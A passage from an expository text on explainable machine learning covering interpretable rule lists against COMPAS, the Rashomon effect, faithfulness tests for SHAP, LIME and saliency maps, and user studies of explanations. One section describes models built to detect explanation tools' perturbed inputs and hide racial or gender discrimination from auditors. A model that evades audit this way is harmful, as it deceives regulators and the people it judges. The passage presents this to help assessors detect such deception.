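3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Take a man of 22 with two prior offences. Rule 1 does not apply because he is over 20, but rule 2 does, so the list predicts a new charge. If he had turned 23 the day before, neither rule 2 nor rule 3 would apply and the prediction would be the opposite. His lawyer can see this in a minute and ask the judge whether one birthday should make such a difference. (Rudin's article prints a version in which rule 2 runs to the age of 23.)

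Angelino and colleagues split the data into ten parts and tested each list on the part that CORELS had not learned from. On average, the lists made correct predictions for 66.5% of people. COMPAS was correct for 66.0%, counting a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of a new charge. The results varied by almost two percentage points from one part to another, so the two were about equally accurate. Predicting "no new charge" for everybody would have been correct 54% of the time, so neither the lists nor COMPAS is very accurate. A CORELS list that does not use sex also matched COMPAS. It predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three.

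The owner of COMPAS, equivant (formerly Northpointe), disputed a similar result from other researchers. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant said it suspected that the researchers had developed and tested their two-question scale on the same people, which would exaggerate its accuracy. That criticism does not apply to CORELS, although a test in a single county does not show how well its rules would work elsewhere. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* also found a simple statistical formula at least as accurate as COMPAS on the COMPAS data, at 68% against 65%. More seriously, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the two-year data compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. The mistake affects the accuracy figures for both CORELS and COMPAS, and it may favour CORELS, which learned from the same data.

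Being readable does not make the rules fair. Like COMPAS, they wrongly predicted a new charge more often for black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because the black defendants in the data were younger on average and had longer criminal records. Rudin, Wang and Coker later replied to critics in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that they were not recommending a very similar list for use, only pointing out that people can see what it computes and criticise it.

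### Secrecy and complexity

COMPAS may itself be a fairly simple model. The company's guide for practitioners gives a formula for the risk of violent crime, which amounts to

score = −w × age − w × age at first arrest + w × history of violence + w × education and work + w × history of noncompliance

Each w is a weight. The weights may all differ, and the guide does not give their values. With the weights and the rules for the last three scales, a defendant could work out the score on a pocket calculator. Rudin classes COMPAS as a black box because of its secrecy rather than its complexity.

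Outsiders can't even check that the formula is right. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) looked at people with no earlier arrests, whose scores should depend on little except age. If the formula were right, the lowest scores at each age would lie on a straight line. Instead they lay on a bent line, with each extra year lowering the score by about 0.2 up to age 22 but by only 0.025 after 48. ProPublica had assumed a straight line when it concluded that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of the same age and criminal record, so its conclusion was unreliable. The company replied that the formula was only an informal description.

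The company also said that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and logic. If so, the score may be explainable to those agencies, but defendants do not have the same access. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard a challenge from a defendant called Loomis (judgment reproduced in California Courts, 2024). The court accepted that he could not review how COMPAS calculated his risk, but held that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as how many times the police had arrested him, and argue that his score was wrong. Loomis could therefore correct a wrong answer but could not find out how much the correction would change his score. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not as the deciding factor.

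Publishing the model would remove this obstacle for COMPAS, and Rudin and colleagues reported in 2020 that the company was trying to do so under a patent. Publication would do little for the online bank's applicants, because their obstacle is the model's complexity. An owner who relies on secrecy also has a reason to make a model complicated, because competitors can easily reconstruct a simple one.

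Complex models are also more prone to data-entry errors, because every extra input is another chance of a mistake. Rudin calculates that if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all forms with 130 entries will contain an error (73%, to be exact). This overstates the problem for COMPAS, since equivant says that most of its 137 questions concern a defendant's needs and that the risk score has only six inputs. But some of those inputs are scales that combine several answers. The violence score draws on up to 26 answers, so the same error rate would put a mistake in up to 23% of forms, compared with 3% for a list that needs only age, sex and prior offences.

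### Why a simple model often exists

It may seem a lucky accident that three rules can match a professional risk score. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that on many problems one should expect it. The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that are nearly as good as the best one:

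R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

Here L(f) is the error of model f, L* is the lowest error among the available models, and ε is the acceptable loss of accuracy. If the best credit model misclassifies 20% of borrowers and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 21%.

In Rudin's explanation, chance limits what any model can predict. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently because one of them loses her job, which no model can foresee from the records. A complicated model that fits such accidents in past data will do worse on new borrowers, so developers must use less complicated functions. Many of these perform about equally well, and together they form the Rashomon set. Simple functions can often approximate them closely, so a large Rashomon set probably contains a model that people can read.

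The argument does not guarantee that a simple model exists for any particular dataset, and if one does, somebody still has to find it. According to *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026), identifying every member of a Rashomon set is computationally infeasible, so researchers work with a sample. But Rudin reports that programs can now list all the good models of certain limited kinds, such as small decision trees. A vendor who says that no readable model was good enough should therefore be able to say which kinds of model the developers tried and how they searched.

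In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition on a problem similar to the online bank's. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin and her co-workers submitted a readable model instead, found no difference in performance, and won a prize. Much of the evidence for her view comes from her own group, but this result came in a competition that others had designed for black boxes.

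A readable model can end up more accurate. When Rudin's team predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The power company's engineers could understand the simple models, so they spotted mistakes in the data. Correcting these mistakes improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm had.

### The price on tables, images and text

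Rudin's argument covers problems in which chance plays a large part, and most of these involve tables of meaningful inputs, such as income or prior offences. Even on tables, readable models are sometimes less accurate than they could be. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable, which was more accurate than other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. On two datasets it also matched the black boxes it was compared with, including XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

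The choice of readable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. The best methods for predicting quantities were symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each input. Methods that explicitly look for the sparsest models took much longer to train, though the extra time matters little to a bank that trains a credit model once a year.

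Images differ from such data because chance plays little part in the right answer. A photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, so a complicated model can benefit from its complexity. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both computer vision and language processing. Her article on black boxes offers a partial remedy for images, a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical parts from its training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network chooses the class using a weighted sum of the similarities, and it was about as accurate as the original network. A birdwatcher can check which parts the network matched but can't read how it calculated the similarities, because a neural network still does that calculation.

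Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs tried a comparable approach for text in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They inserted a layer of concepts just before the output of a language model with eight billion parameters, and labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and from an unlabelled remainder. On average benchmark performance, the model came within about 10% of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the loss from adding the layer did not grow with scale.

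This is good evidence that a language model can have some readable parts with only modest drawbacks, though it does not show that the model can be its own explanation in the way that three rules can. A user may learn that a certain concept raised a word's score, but billions of unreadable numbers determined how active that concept was. No known rule list can write a letter or summarise a contract, so vendors of software for these tasks will nearly always have to rely on added explanations.

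Some critics say that a more accurate black box can be worth using even when a readable model exists. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. *Stop comparing spells* describes two hypothetical models that warn of cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five measurements that doctors understand and catches 75% of cases, while the other uses hundreds of variables and catches 85%. The article argues that such gaps often exist because developers have invested too little in the readable model. That is a good reason to keep looking for a better readable model, but it does not help a hospital that has already looked and must choose today. The hospital should first compare false alarms, since a model can catch more cases by sounding the alarm more often. If the opaque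 model is still better, choosing it may save lives, but the hospital then can't claim that the model's form makes it explainable.

### Readable only in principle

Nobody can understand a decision tree with thousands of branches as a whole. CORELS keeps its list of rules short by penalizing the number of rules. Rudin describes another approach, in which the whole model can be long but each explanation is short. A lender could have hundreds of grounds for refusal, such as "at least four bad past debts" or "a recent late payment and a high share of late accounts", and refuse an applicant if at least one applies. A refused applicant then needs to see only one ground that applies to her.

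This works for telling her why the lender refused her, but less well for telling her what to change, because a second ground for refusal may also apply and she would discover it only after dealing with the first. The lender should therefore list every ground that applies. The validator, who has to judge the whole model, would still face hundreds of grounds.

*No silver bullet* argues that the reasons people read off an interpretable model by hand can include conditions that make no difference. This can happen even with a list as short as the CORELS one. A woman of 30 with five prior offences might say that the list predicts a new charge because she is not a man of 18 to 20, is not 21 or 22, and has more than three prior offences. Only the last condition matters, because the two rules above it also predict a new charge, so anyone with five prior offences gets the same prediction at any age.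 A reader can work this out for three rules but might not for thirty. The article proposes having software compute a correct reason with no unnecessary conditions, which is fast for decision trees and rule lists. Such a reason is exactly true of the model, unlike an approximation of a black box.

A simple model's inputs can also be opaque. Imagine that the credit union replaced its three rules with one: "We refuse anyone whose agency score is below 620." Every applicant could predict the decision from her score. But if the agency calculates the score with a secret formula or a large neural network, a refused applicant would not know why her score was too low or how to raise it. An assessor should therefore trace each input back to something the audience can recognise and check, such as a missed payment or a monthly income. A model with three rules has few inputs to trace, but one opaque input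 is enough to make the decision unexplainable to applicants who want to know what to change.

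## Testing whether an explanation is true of the system

When a vendor adds explanations to a model that people can't read, someone has to check those explanations against the model. An assessor can alter the model or its inputs, rerun the explanation tool, try others, and look for signs that someone built the model to mislead the tool. To interpret the results properly, the assessor also needs to know which question the explanation answers.

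### One refusal and three correct answers

Imagine a lender whose system refuses an applicant if her income is low or her debt is high. One applicant has both problems and wants to know how much each contributed to her refusal. Let 1 stand for refusal and 0 for approval, and compare her with a reference applicant who has a good income and little debt:

| Income | Debt | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Good (reference) | Low (reference) | 0 |
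| Low | Low | 1 |
| Good | High | 1 |
| Low (hers) | High (hers) | 1 |

To calculate Shapley values, start from the reference applicant and switch to the refused applicant's figures one at a time, in both possible orders. If income switches first, the output rises from 0 to 1, so income gets 1. Debt then changes nothing and gets 0. In the other order, debt gets 1 and income gets 0. The averages are:

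income = (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5

debt = (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5

Another method starts from her actual application and improves one factor at a time. With a good income she would still have too much debt, so the output stays at 1 and income gets 1 − 1 = 0. Debt gets 0 for the same reason. A third answer, the counterfactual explanation, is that the lender would have approved her only if both her income and her debt had been different.

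All three answers are correct. The Shapley values divide the difference between her result and the reference applicant's. The zeros mean that correcting either factor alone would not have helped her, and the counterfactual shows what would have. If she took 0.5 to mean "half the problem", she might find a better-paid job, keep her debts, and be refused again. The 0.5 also depends on the reference. If the tool compared her with the average of all applicants, 40% of whom the system refuses, the difference would be only 0.6, and each factor would get 0.3.

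Measures of faithfulness differ in the same way. "Sufficiency" checks whether the output survives when the tester keeps only the factors that the explanation names, and "comprehensiveness" checks whether the output falls when the tester removes them. An explanation that names only her low income scores perfectly on sufficiency, because low income alone leads to refusal, but as badly as possible on comprehensiveness, because her debt still leads to refusal when low income is removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. It argues that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims about the model, which alternative inputs the claim covers, and how to combine the results.

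The purpose of the explanation can settle some of this. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for American refusal notices. It groups related inputs into factors, calculates their Shapley values against an approved reference profile, and selects the factors with the largest values. For this applicant, a notice with two reasons would list income and debt. That suits Regulation B, which forbids leaving out a principal reason, whereas correcting one factor at a time would yield no reasons. However, the notices are also meant to help people improve their applications, and for that she needs to know that changing one factor is not enough.

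### Changing the model

An explanation that stays the same whatever the model has learned can't explain that model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test for saliency methods, which highlight important pixels. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until nothing it had learned was left. After each step they produced the saliency maps again and measured how similar they were to the originals.

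Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps for a random network differed from their maps for a trained one. Plain gradients measure how a tiny change in each pixel affects the output, and GradCAM uses gradients from one of the network's later layers. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps were almost the same for the random and trained networks. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model.

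The results for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, show that judging maps by eye can mislead. A bird's outline remained visible in its maps after the researchers randomised many layers. But the signs of the scores, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the classification, lost all correlation with the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

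Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks matched the shuffled labels on over 95% of their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures. A hospital that used such a method on CT scans might get convincing highlights from a network that had learned nothing about disease.

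A later reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the test results, including those for Guided BackProp, depend on the data. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and Guided BackProp passed. Their maps highlighted that object and differed visibly from those of a random network. A picture of a single bird may contain little else to highlight, so an assessor should choose cases in which several things could have mattered and it is known which one did.

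The online bank's validator could run this test in an afternoon. She would copy the network, replace the copy's weights with random numbers, and run the attribution tool on the same applications. If the forty lines hardly changed, she would know that they reflected the application form rather than what the network had learned.

### Changing the inputs

If card balances mattered most to a refusal, changing them should affect the output more than changing a minor input. A deletion test therefore removes inputs in order of their supposed importance and records how fast the output falls. An insertion test starts with an empty input and restores the parts in the same order.

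A network needs a value for every input, so the tester can't remove one without replacing it. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods in these tests depends heavily on the replacement. In a credit model, a card balance of zero is a real value that probably counts in the applicant's favor, while the average balance might be worse than the applicant's own. A vendor who reports a deletion score should say which replacement they used and whether the ranking holds with others.

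Some methods pass certain tests by design. For example, one common measure checks whether the scores add up to the change in the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods with this property built in, such as SHAP, pass trivially. For these methods, a pass shows only that the software's arithmetic is correct.

Combining many measures doesn't remove the problem. *DeepFaith* (2025) compares explanation methods on ten measures of faithfulness and averages their ranks. In one of its comparisons, the paper's own method had an average rank of 3.4, ahead of Kernel SHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) at 4.2, LIME at 12.3 and plain gradients at 13.2. Yet plain gradients did better on infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict changes in the output, with 0.004 against 0.089 for *DeepFaith*'s method. The average rank would therefore be a bad guide for someone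 who needed to predict the effect of small changes.

More direct evidence comes from intervening on features and comparing the effects with the explanation's scores. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this with 116 features inside a language model, which are patterns in its internal values that researchers can strengthen or weaken. With a simple linear classifier, SHAP scores correlated moderately with the size of a feature's effect (0.26) but not with its direction (−0.05). The classifier's own weights correlated better with direction (0.41).

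### What an attribution score cannot predict

There is a mathematical reason for such failures. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get by itself.

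The theorem concerns a user who knows only these scores and wants to find out how the model behaves when one input changes a little, for example whether the estimated risk rises or falls with card balances. No rule for reading the scores can guarantee a better result than guessing. In symbols:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the chance of recognising a model in which the risk rises, and specificity is the chance of recognising one in which it falls. Each is the chance for whichever model of that kind is hardest to recognise. Someone who ignored the scores and answered "rises" 70% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which reaches the limit.

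A model with one input shows why, because completeness forces that input's score to equal the model's output minus the average output. If an applicant's estimated risk is 27% and the average is 20%, her card balance, the only input, gets +7 points whether the risk rises, falls or stays level as the balance grows from its present value. For models with more inputs, the proof keeps the model's behaviour fixed near the applicant and changes it for people unlike her, which can give the score any desired value.

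The theorem depends on two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the reference data include some values outside the range of interest.
- The model could be any member of a family flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks qualify, but linear models don't.

Because of the second assumption, the theorem shows only that users need to know more about the network than the SHAP scores contain before they can predict its behaviour. It does not show that SHAP misdescribes any particular network. SHAP is both complete and linear, so the theorem also doesn't mean that no method can be both, although a 2026 paper on unstable rankings, discussed below, summarises it that way.

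The scores might be more reliable on real networks than in the theorem's worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then used the scores to decide whether to raise or lower an input to increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to an input at all. They found the right answers by running each network on altered copies of the same case. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

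These networks were small, and the experiments did not include the combinations of decision trees commonly used for tabular data. But scores can be wrong even for simple functions. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for one family of single-input formulas, a complete and linear score has the wrong sign in at least a quarter of cases. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that attribution to individual inputs can fail on very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, and that scoring groups of inputs together can help. The Wells Fargo procedure also groups its inputs.

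Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing its inputs and rerunning it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a network's sensitivity to any of ten pixels more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided that the output cannot change faster than a known rate. Far fewer runs may be enough to answer one question about one applicant. The bank employee who lowers the card balances by $900 and reruns the network is using this method.

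### How far one answer reaches

Rerunning the network shows what happens if an applicant pays off $900. She can't be sure that the result still holds if she pays off $1,000, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out more of the ways the model could behave on other cases than the decision alone does. An ordinary counterfactual is not informative for an arbitrarily complex model, because the model could approve her at $900 and refuse her at $901.

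Similar results hold for gradients, SHAP and most of the if-then rules that Anchors produces. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even if the scores are exact and any finite number of cases is explained. It becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the depth. A counterfactual is always informative if it is the nearest one, because the applicant then knows that no smaller change would have changed the decision. But search programs rarely guarantee that the one they find is the nearest.

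These results concern what a user can conclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open what a user could conclude with high probability, which an applicant may reasonably accept. As a remedy, they suggest telling users how quickly the model's output can change. Suppose the bank knows its estimate never moves by more than one percentage point when card balances change by $200 or less. The applicant's estimate would be 24% if her balances were $900 lower, and the bank refuses people above 25%. Any reduction between $700 and $1,100 would therefore have secured approval, other things being equal. If the bank cannot prove such a limit, it can run the network at many points in the range and tell her which ones it tried.

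### Running the tool again

LIME creates its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. Sovrano and colleagues gave it their lowest stability rating for this reason, judging from the literature rather than measuring it. Exact Shapley values don't vary between runs with the same model and reference data, but sampled estimates can.

An assessor can measure this easily. Suppose she runs LIME twenty times on one refusal, and card balances come first in thirteen runs and income in seven. The main reason in the bank's letter would then depend on which run the software used. She should ask the bank to increase the number of altered copies until the order stops changing between runs. If it never does, the bank can report the two factors as equally important or stop ranking them.

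Another test is to retrain the model on the same data with a different random starting point and check whether the explanation changes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) surveyed 77 public datasets and found that SHAP rankings were unstable under such retraining in 68% of them. Its example is a credit model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. Over twenty training runs, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half.

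Caraker and colleagues proved, and checked by computer, that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of inputs in order) at once. This is because two equally good models can rely on the inputs in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must therefore change between them, while one that stays the same is wrong about one of the models unless it declares a tie, which makes it incomplete. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting a tie between interchangeable inputs.

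This instability is not necessarily a fault in the explanation. Methods failed Adebayo and colleagues' test if their output stayed the same when the model changed, so a faithful method should give different results for models that work differently. An average over 25 models could misdescribe the model that refused a particular applicant. The flips weaken general claims such as "income is the main driver of our lending decisions", because retraining might reverse them. Madsen and colleagues similarly argue that even faithful post hoc explanations can be arbitrary when several models fit the data equally well.

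### Comparing different methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled a bankruptcy that counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

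The interviewees did not expect the numbers to match, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. They cared whether the methods picked the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures, such as:

feature agreement = inputs on both top-k lists / k

For example, one tool might rank card balances, income, missed payments and loan size as the top four inputs, while another ranks card balances, telephone numbers, income and age of account. Two inputs are on both lists, so feature agreement is 2/4 = 0.5. Only card balances are in the same position on both, so rank agreement is 1/4 = 0.25. An American lender that gave four reasons would send quite different notices depending on the tool.

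Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which had only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about large patches (rank correlation 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a rank correlation of about zero for single pixels.

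In a separate study, practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. Those who chose one often preferred Kernel SHAP. But in 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For the applicant with low income and high debt, the scores of 0.5 and 0 were both correct. If two tools disagree, the assessor should first check whether they measure the same thing against the same reference. If they do, at least one of them is inaccurate, and rerunning the model on altered inputs may show which.

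Agreement between explanation methods proves even less. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more about them. Developers can therefore control how much the methods disagree. If a vendor's tools all agree, the vendor may have trained the model for agreement, and the assessor should ask whether it did.

### Looking for manipulation

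The checks so far assume that the vendor is honest. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminate openly but whose explanations look harmless. Their method works because LIME and SHAP explain a decision by running the model on altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. For instance, LIME's random noise might turn two prior offences into 2.4.

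The dishonest model combines a detector with two decision rules. The detector, trained on real records and altered copies, classifies each input as real or altered. If it classifies the input as real, the model applies a discriminatory rule, such as "high risk if the defendant is African American". Otherwise, the model applies a harmless rule based on a feature unrelated to race. The model therefore applies the discriminatory rule to real people, while the explanation tool mostly tests the harmless one.

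Slack and colleagues tested this on three datasets. The figures are the share of test cases in which the attack moved the top position from race or gender to a harmless input, when the harmless rule used one input:

| Dataset | Sensitive input | LIME misled | SHAP misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% |

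SHAP was somewhat harder to mislead. When the harmless rule used two inputs, the attack succeeded in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases. On real cases, the models built to mislead SHAP matched the discriminatory rule 91% of the time on COMPAS, 80% on German Credit and 75% on Communities and Crime, whereas the models built to mislead LIME always matched it.

The tools were right in one sense, because they described how the model treated the altered inputs, but no real person has such inputs. An assessor can avoid being misled by looking at decisions about real people. The discriminatory rules in this experiment used only race or gender, so a table of decisions by group would have exposed them. A model that discriminated more subtly would be harder to catch this way.

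Comparing methods can also help, because the models that Slack and colleagues built to mislead LIME did not work against SHAP. Others have proposed more robust tools, such as the one in *SHLIME* (2025). In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) surveyed more than 300 publications and concluded that post hoc methods cannot certify that a model applies the same reasoning to different groups. This conclusion is broader than the experiments with LIME and SHAP support, but it is a sound rule for anyone who can run a model but not inspect it. A regulator who can also inspect the code might find the detector.

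### What defenders of these methods reply

Supporters of feature attribution can accept nearly all of these results and still defend the methods, because a method that fails at one task may be good at another. Günther and colleagues say that their own results do not make local explanations useless, since people who explore data or look for bugs can tolerate an occasional wrong lead. The bank's validator used the attribution scores to find a lead, the telephone numbers, and then established their effect by rerunning the network, so misleading scores would have wasted an hour of her time.

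Defenders can also point out that exact Shapley values have guarantees that rival methods lack. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the difference meets their three conditions. Caraker and colleagues say that their theorem is not a criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes the values for each model. If a model adds up a separate effect for each input, SHAP returns each exact effect minus its average.

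These are good reasons to use SHAP for dividing a difference fairly. But the guarantees cover only that division, not what would happen if an input were different. SHAP values for large networks are also usually estimates, so a vendor who cites the guarantees should show how close the estimates are to the exact values, for example on a smaller model for which the software can compute both.

### What a failed test does to the claim

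A failed test rarely makes every statement about a system false. It usually rules out one kind of statement and leaves a narrower one standing:

| What the assessor finds | What the vendor can no longer claim | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation stays the same when the weights are random | That it explains this model | It describes the input, as an edge detector does |
| Changing an input does not have the expected effect | That people can use the scores to decide what to change | The scores divide the difference from the stated reference |
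| Runs on the same model disagree | That one input was the main reason | The inputs that come near the top in every run mattered |
| Retrained models get different rankings | That an input drives the lender's decisions in general | The explanation is correct for the model now in use |
| Different methods disagree | That the result is "the" explanation | Each method correctly answers its own question |
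| The model treats altered inputs differently from real ones | Anything that rests on LIME or SHAP, especially that the model is fair | Findings from decisions about real people |

In the form for stating a claim, these results belong under the content the explanation has to get right. The bank might have written, "The letter correctly identifies the reasons for refusal." If the scores poorly predict what happens when inputs change, the bank can narrow this to "The letter correctly divides the difference between the applicant's estimated risk and the average applicant's." The narrower claim may be true, but it no longer supports the purpose of helping people apply again.

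The bank could instead keep the purpose and change the explanation. An assessor can test the statement "with card balances $900 lower, we would have approved your loan" without an attribution tool. She enters the lower balances, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the bank's whole system, including the threshold, approves the application. She repeats this for a sample of refused applicants and counts how many of the bank's statements are correct.

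## Testing whether the intended audience understands

Applicants can misread the bank's sentence about card balances even if it is true of every refused applicant in the sample. One may take it as a promise, borrow $900 elsewhere to pay off her cards, and be refused again. NIST's Meaningful principle requires the audience to understand an explanation, and rerunning the network can't show whether they do. Somebody has to give the explanation to applicants and find out what they can do with it.

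### How rarely researchers ask the audience

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) counted how many XAI papers report such a test. They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus and found 18,254 papers on XAI, of which only 253 also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Three people with a background in XAI scored each of the 253 and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the rest, 128 had tested a method with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254. In some of the other 109, the researchers claimed that their method was explainable by design and so needed no test.

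The true share is probably higher. The search looked for "human" or "user" just before a few words such as "experiment", "test" or "interview", but not before "study", so it missed abstracts that mention only a "user study", a very common term for this kind of research. The total also includes papers that use XAI for scientific discovery, where Suh and colleagues accept that a wider test may be unnecessary. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%.

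*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), by Meike Nauta and colleagues, found a higher rate of user testing in a narrower set of papers. Of more than 300 papers from major conferences that introduced an XAI method, one in five tested the method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. The one-in-five figure is the better guide to how often new methods are tested with users, because every paper in the review had a method to test.

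Even a paper with a user test may prove little. Of the 128 such papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students, although such tools are often meant for professionals such as doctors or pilots. Many asked questions like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" A vendor who cites a user study should therefore be able to say who took part and what they had to do.

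### What each measure can show

| Measure | A question the bank might ask | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | "Will the system approve this application?" | People can anticipate the system in cases like those tested | Whether they know the reason |
| Predicting the effect of a change | "Would we have approved you with card balances $600 lower?" | People can use the explanation to plan | Whether they could do so for other changes |
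| Spotting errors | "Which of these refusals is a mistake?" | People notice when the system fails | How often they reject correct outputs |
| Making better decisions | "Should you override this refusal?" | People decide better with the explanation | Whether they understood it or just followed the system more |
| Reported satisfaction or trust | "Did the letter help you to understand?" | People like the explanation | Whether they understood anything |

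Which measure to use depends on the explanation's purpose. An explanation for a refused applicant who wants to apply again needs the second measure, and one for a loan officer who has to catch the network's mistakes needs the third.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) used the first two tests with 1,000 people, on models that researchers usually consider readable. People answered less accurately when a model needed more calculations to reach its output.

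*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more faithful explanations help people predict a system's output. The 200 participants saw curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, based on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. Random ups and downs disguised the peaks and valleys. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that supposedly mattered, and the highlight overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's choice for 20 new curves.

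Guessing would have produced 50% correct answers. The four groups averaged 69%, 62%, 54% and 53%, so people learned very little from the two least faithful kinds of heatmap. Even with perfectly faithful heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 answers right, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern the AI used. The other 11 had presumably learned to work with the heatmap without understanding the pattern, or could not put it into words.

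Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to their accuracy. In the group with the least faithful heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group did barely better than guessing. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. A company that relies on a satisfaction survey is therefore least likely to notice a problem when its explanations are wrong.

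Trust has the same weakness. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and users' trust. More trust is good only if the systems deserve it, and the correlation can't show whether they did.

A company also can't assume that a type of explanation that worked elsewhere will work for its own audience, so the bank has to test its letter on its own applicants. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a loan experiment in which people given counterfactual explanations reported understanding them less well than people given feature-based explanations did. But *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a trial with 118 non-experts in which counterfactual explanations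 did better than LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

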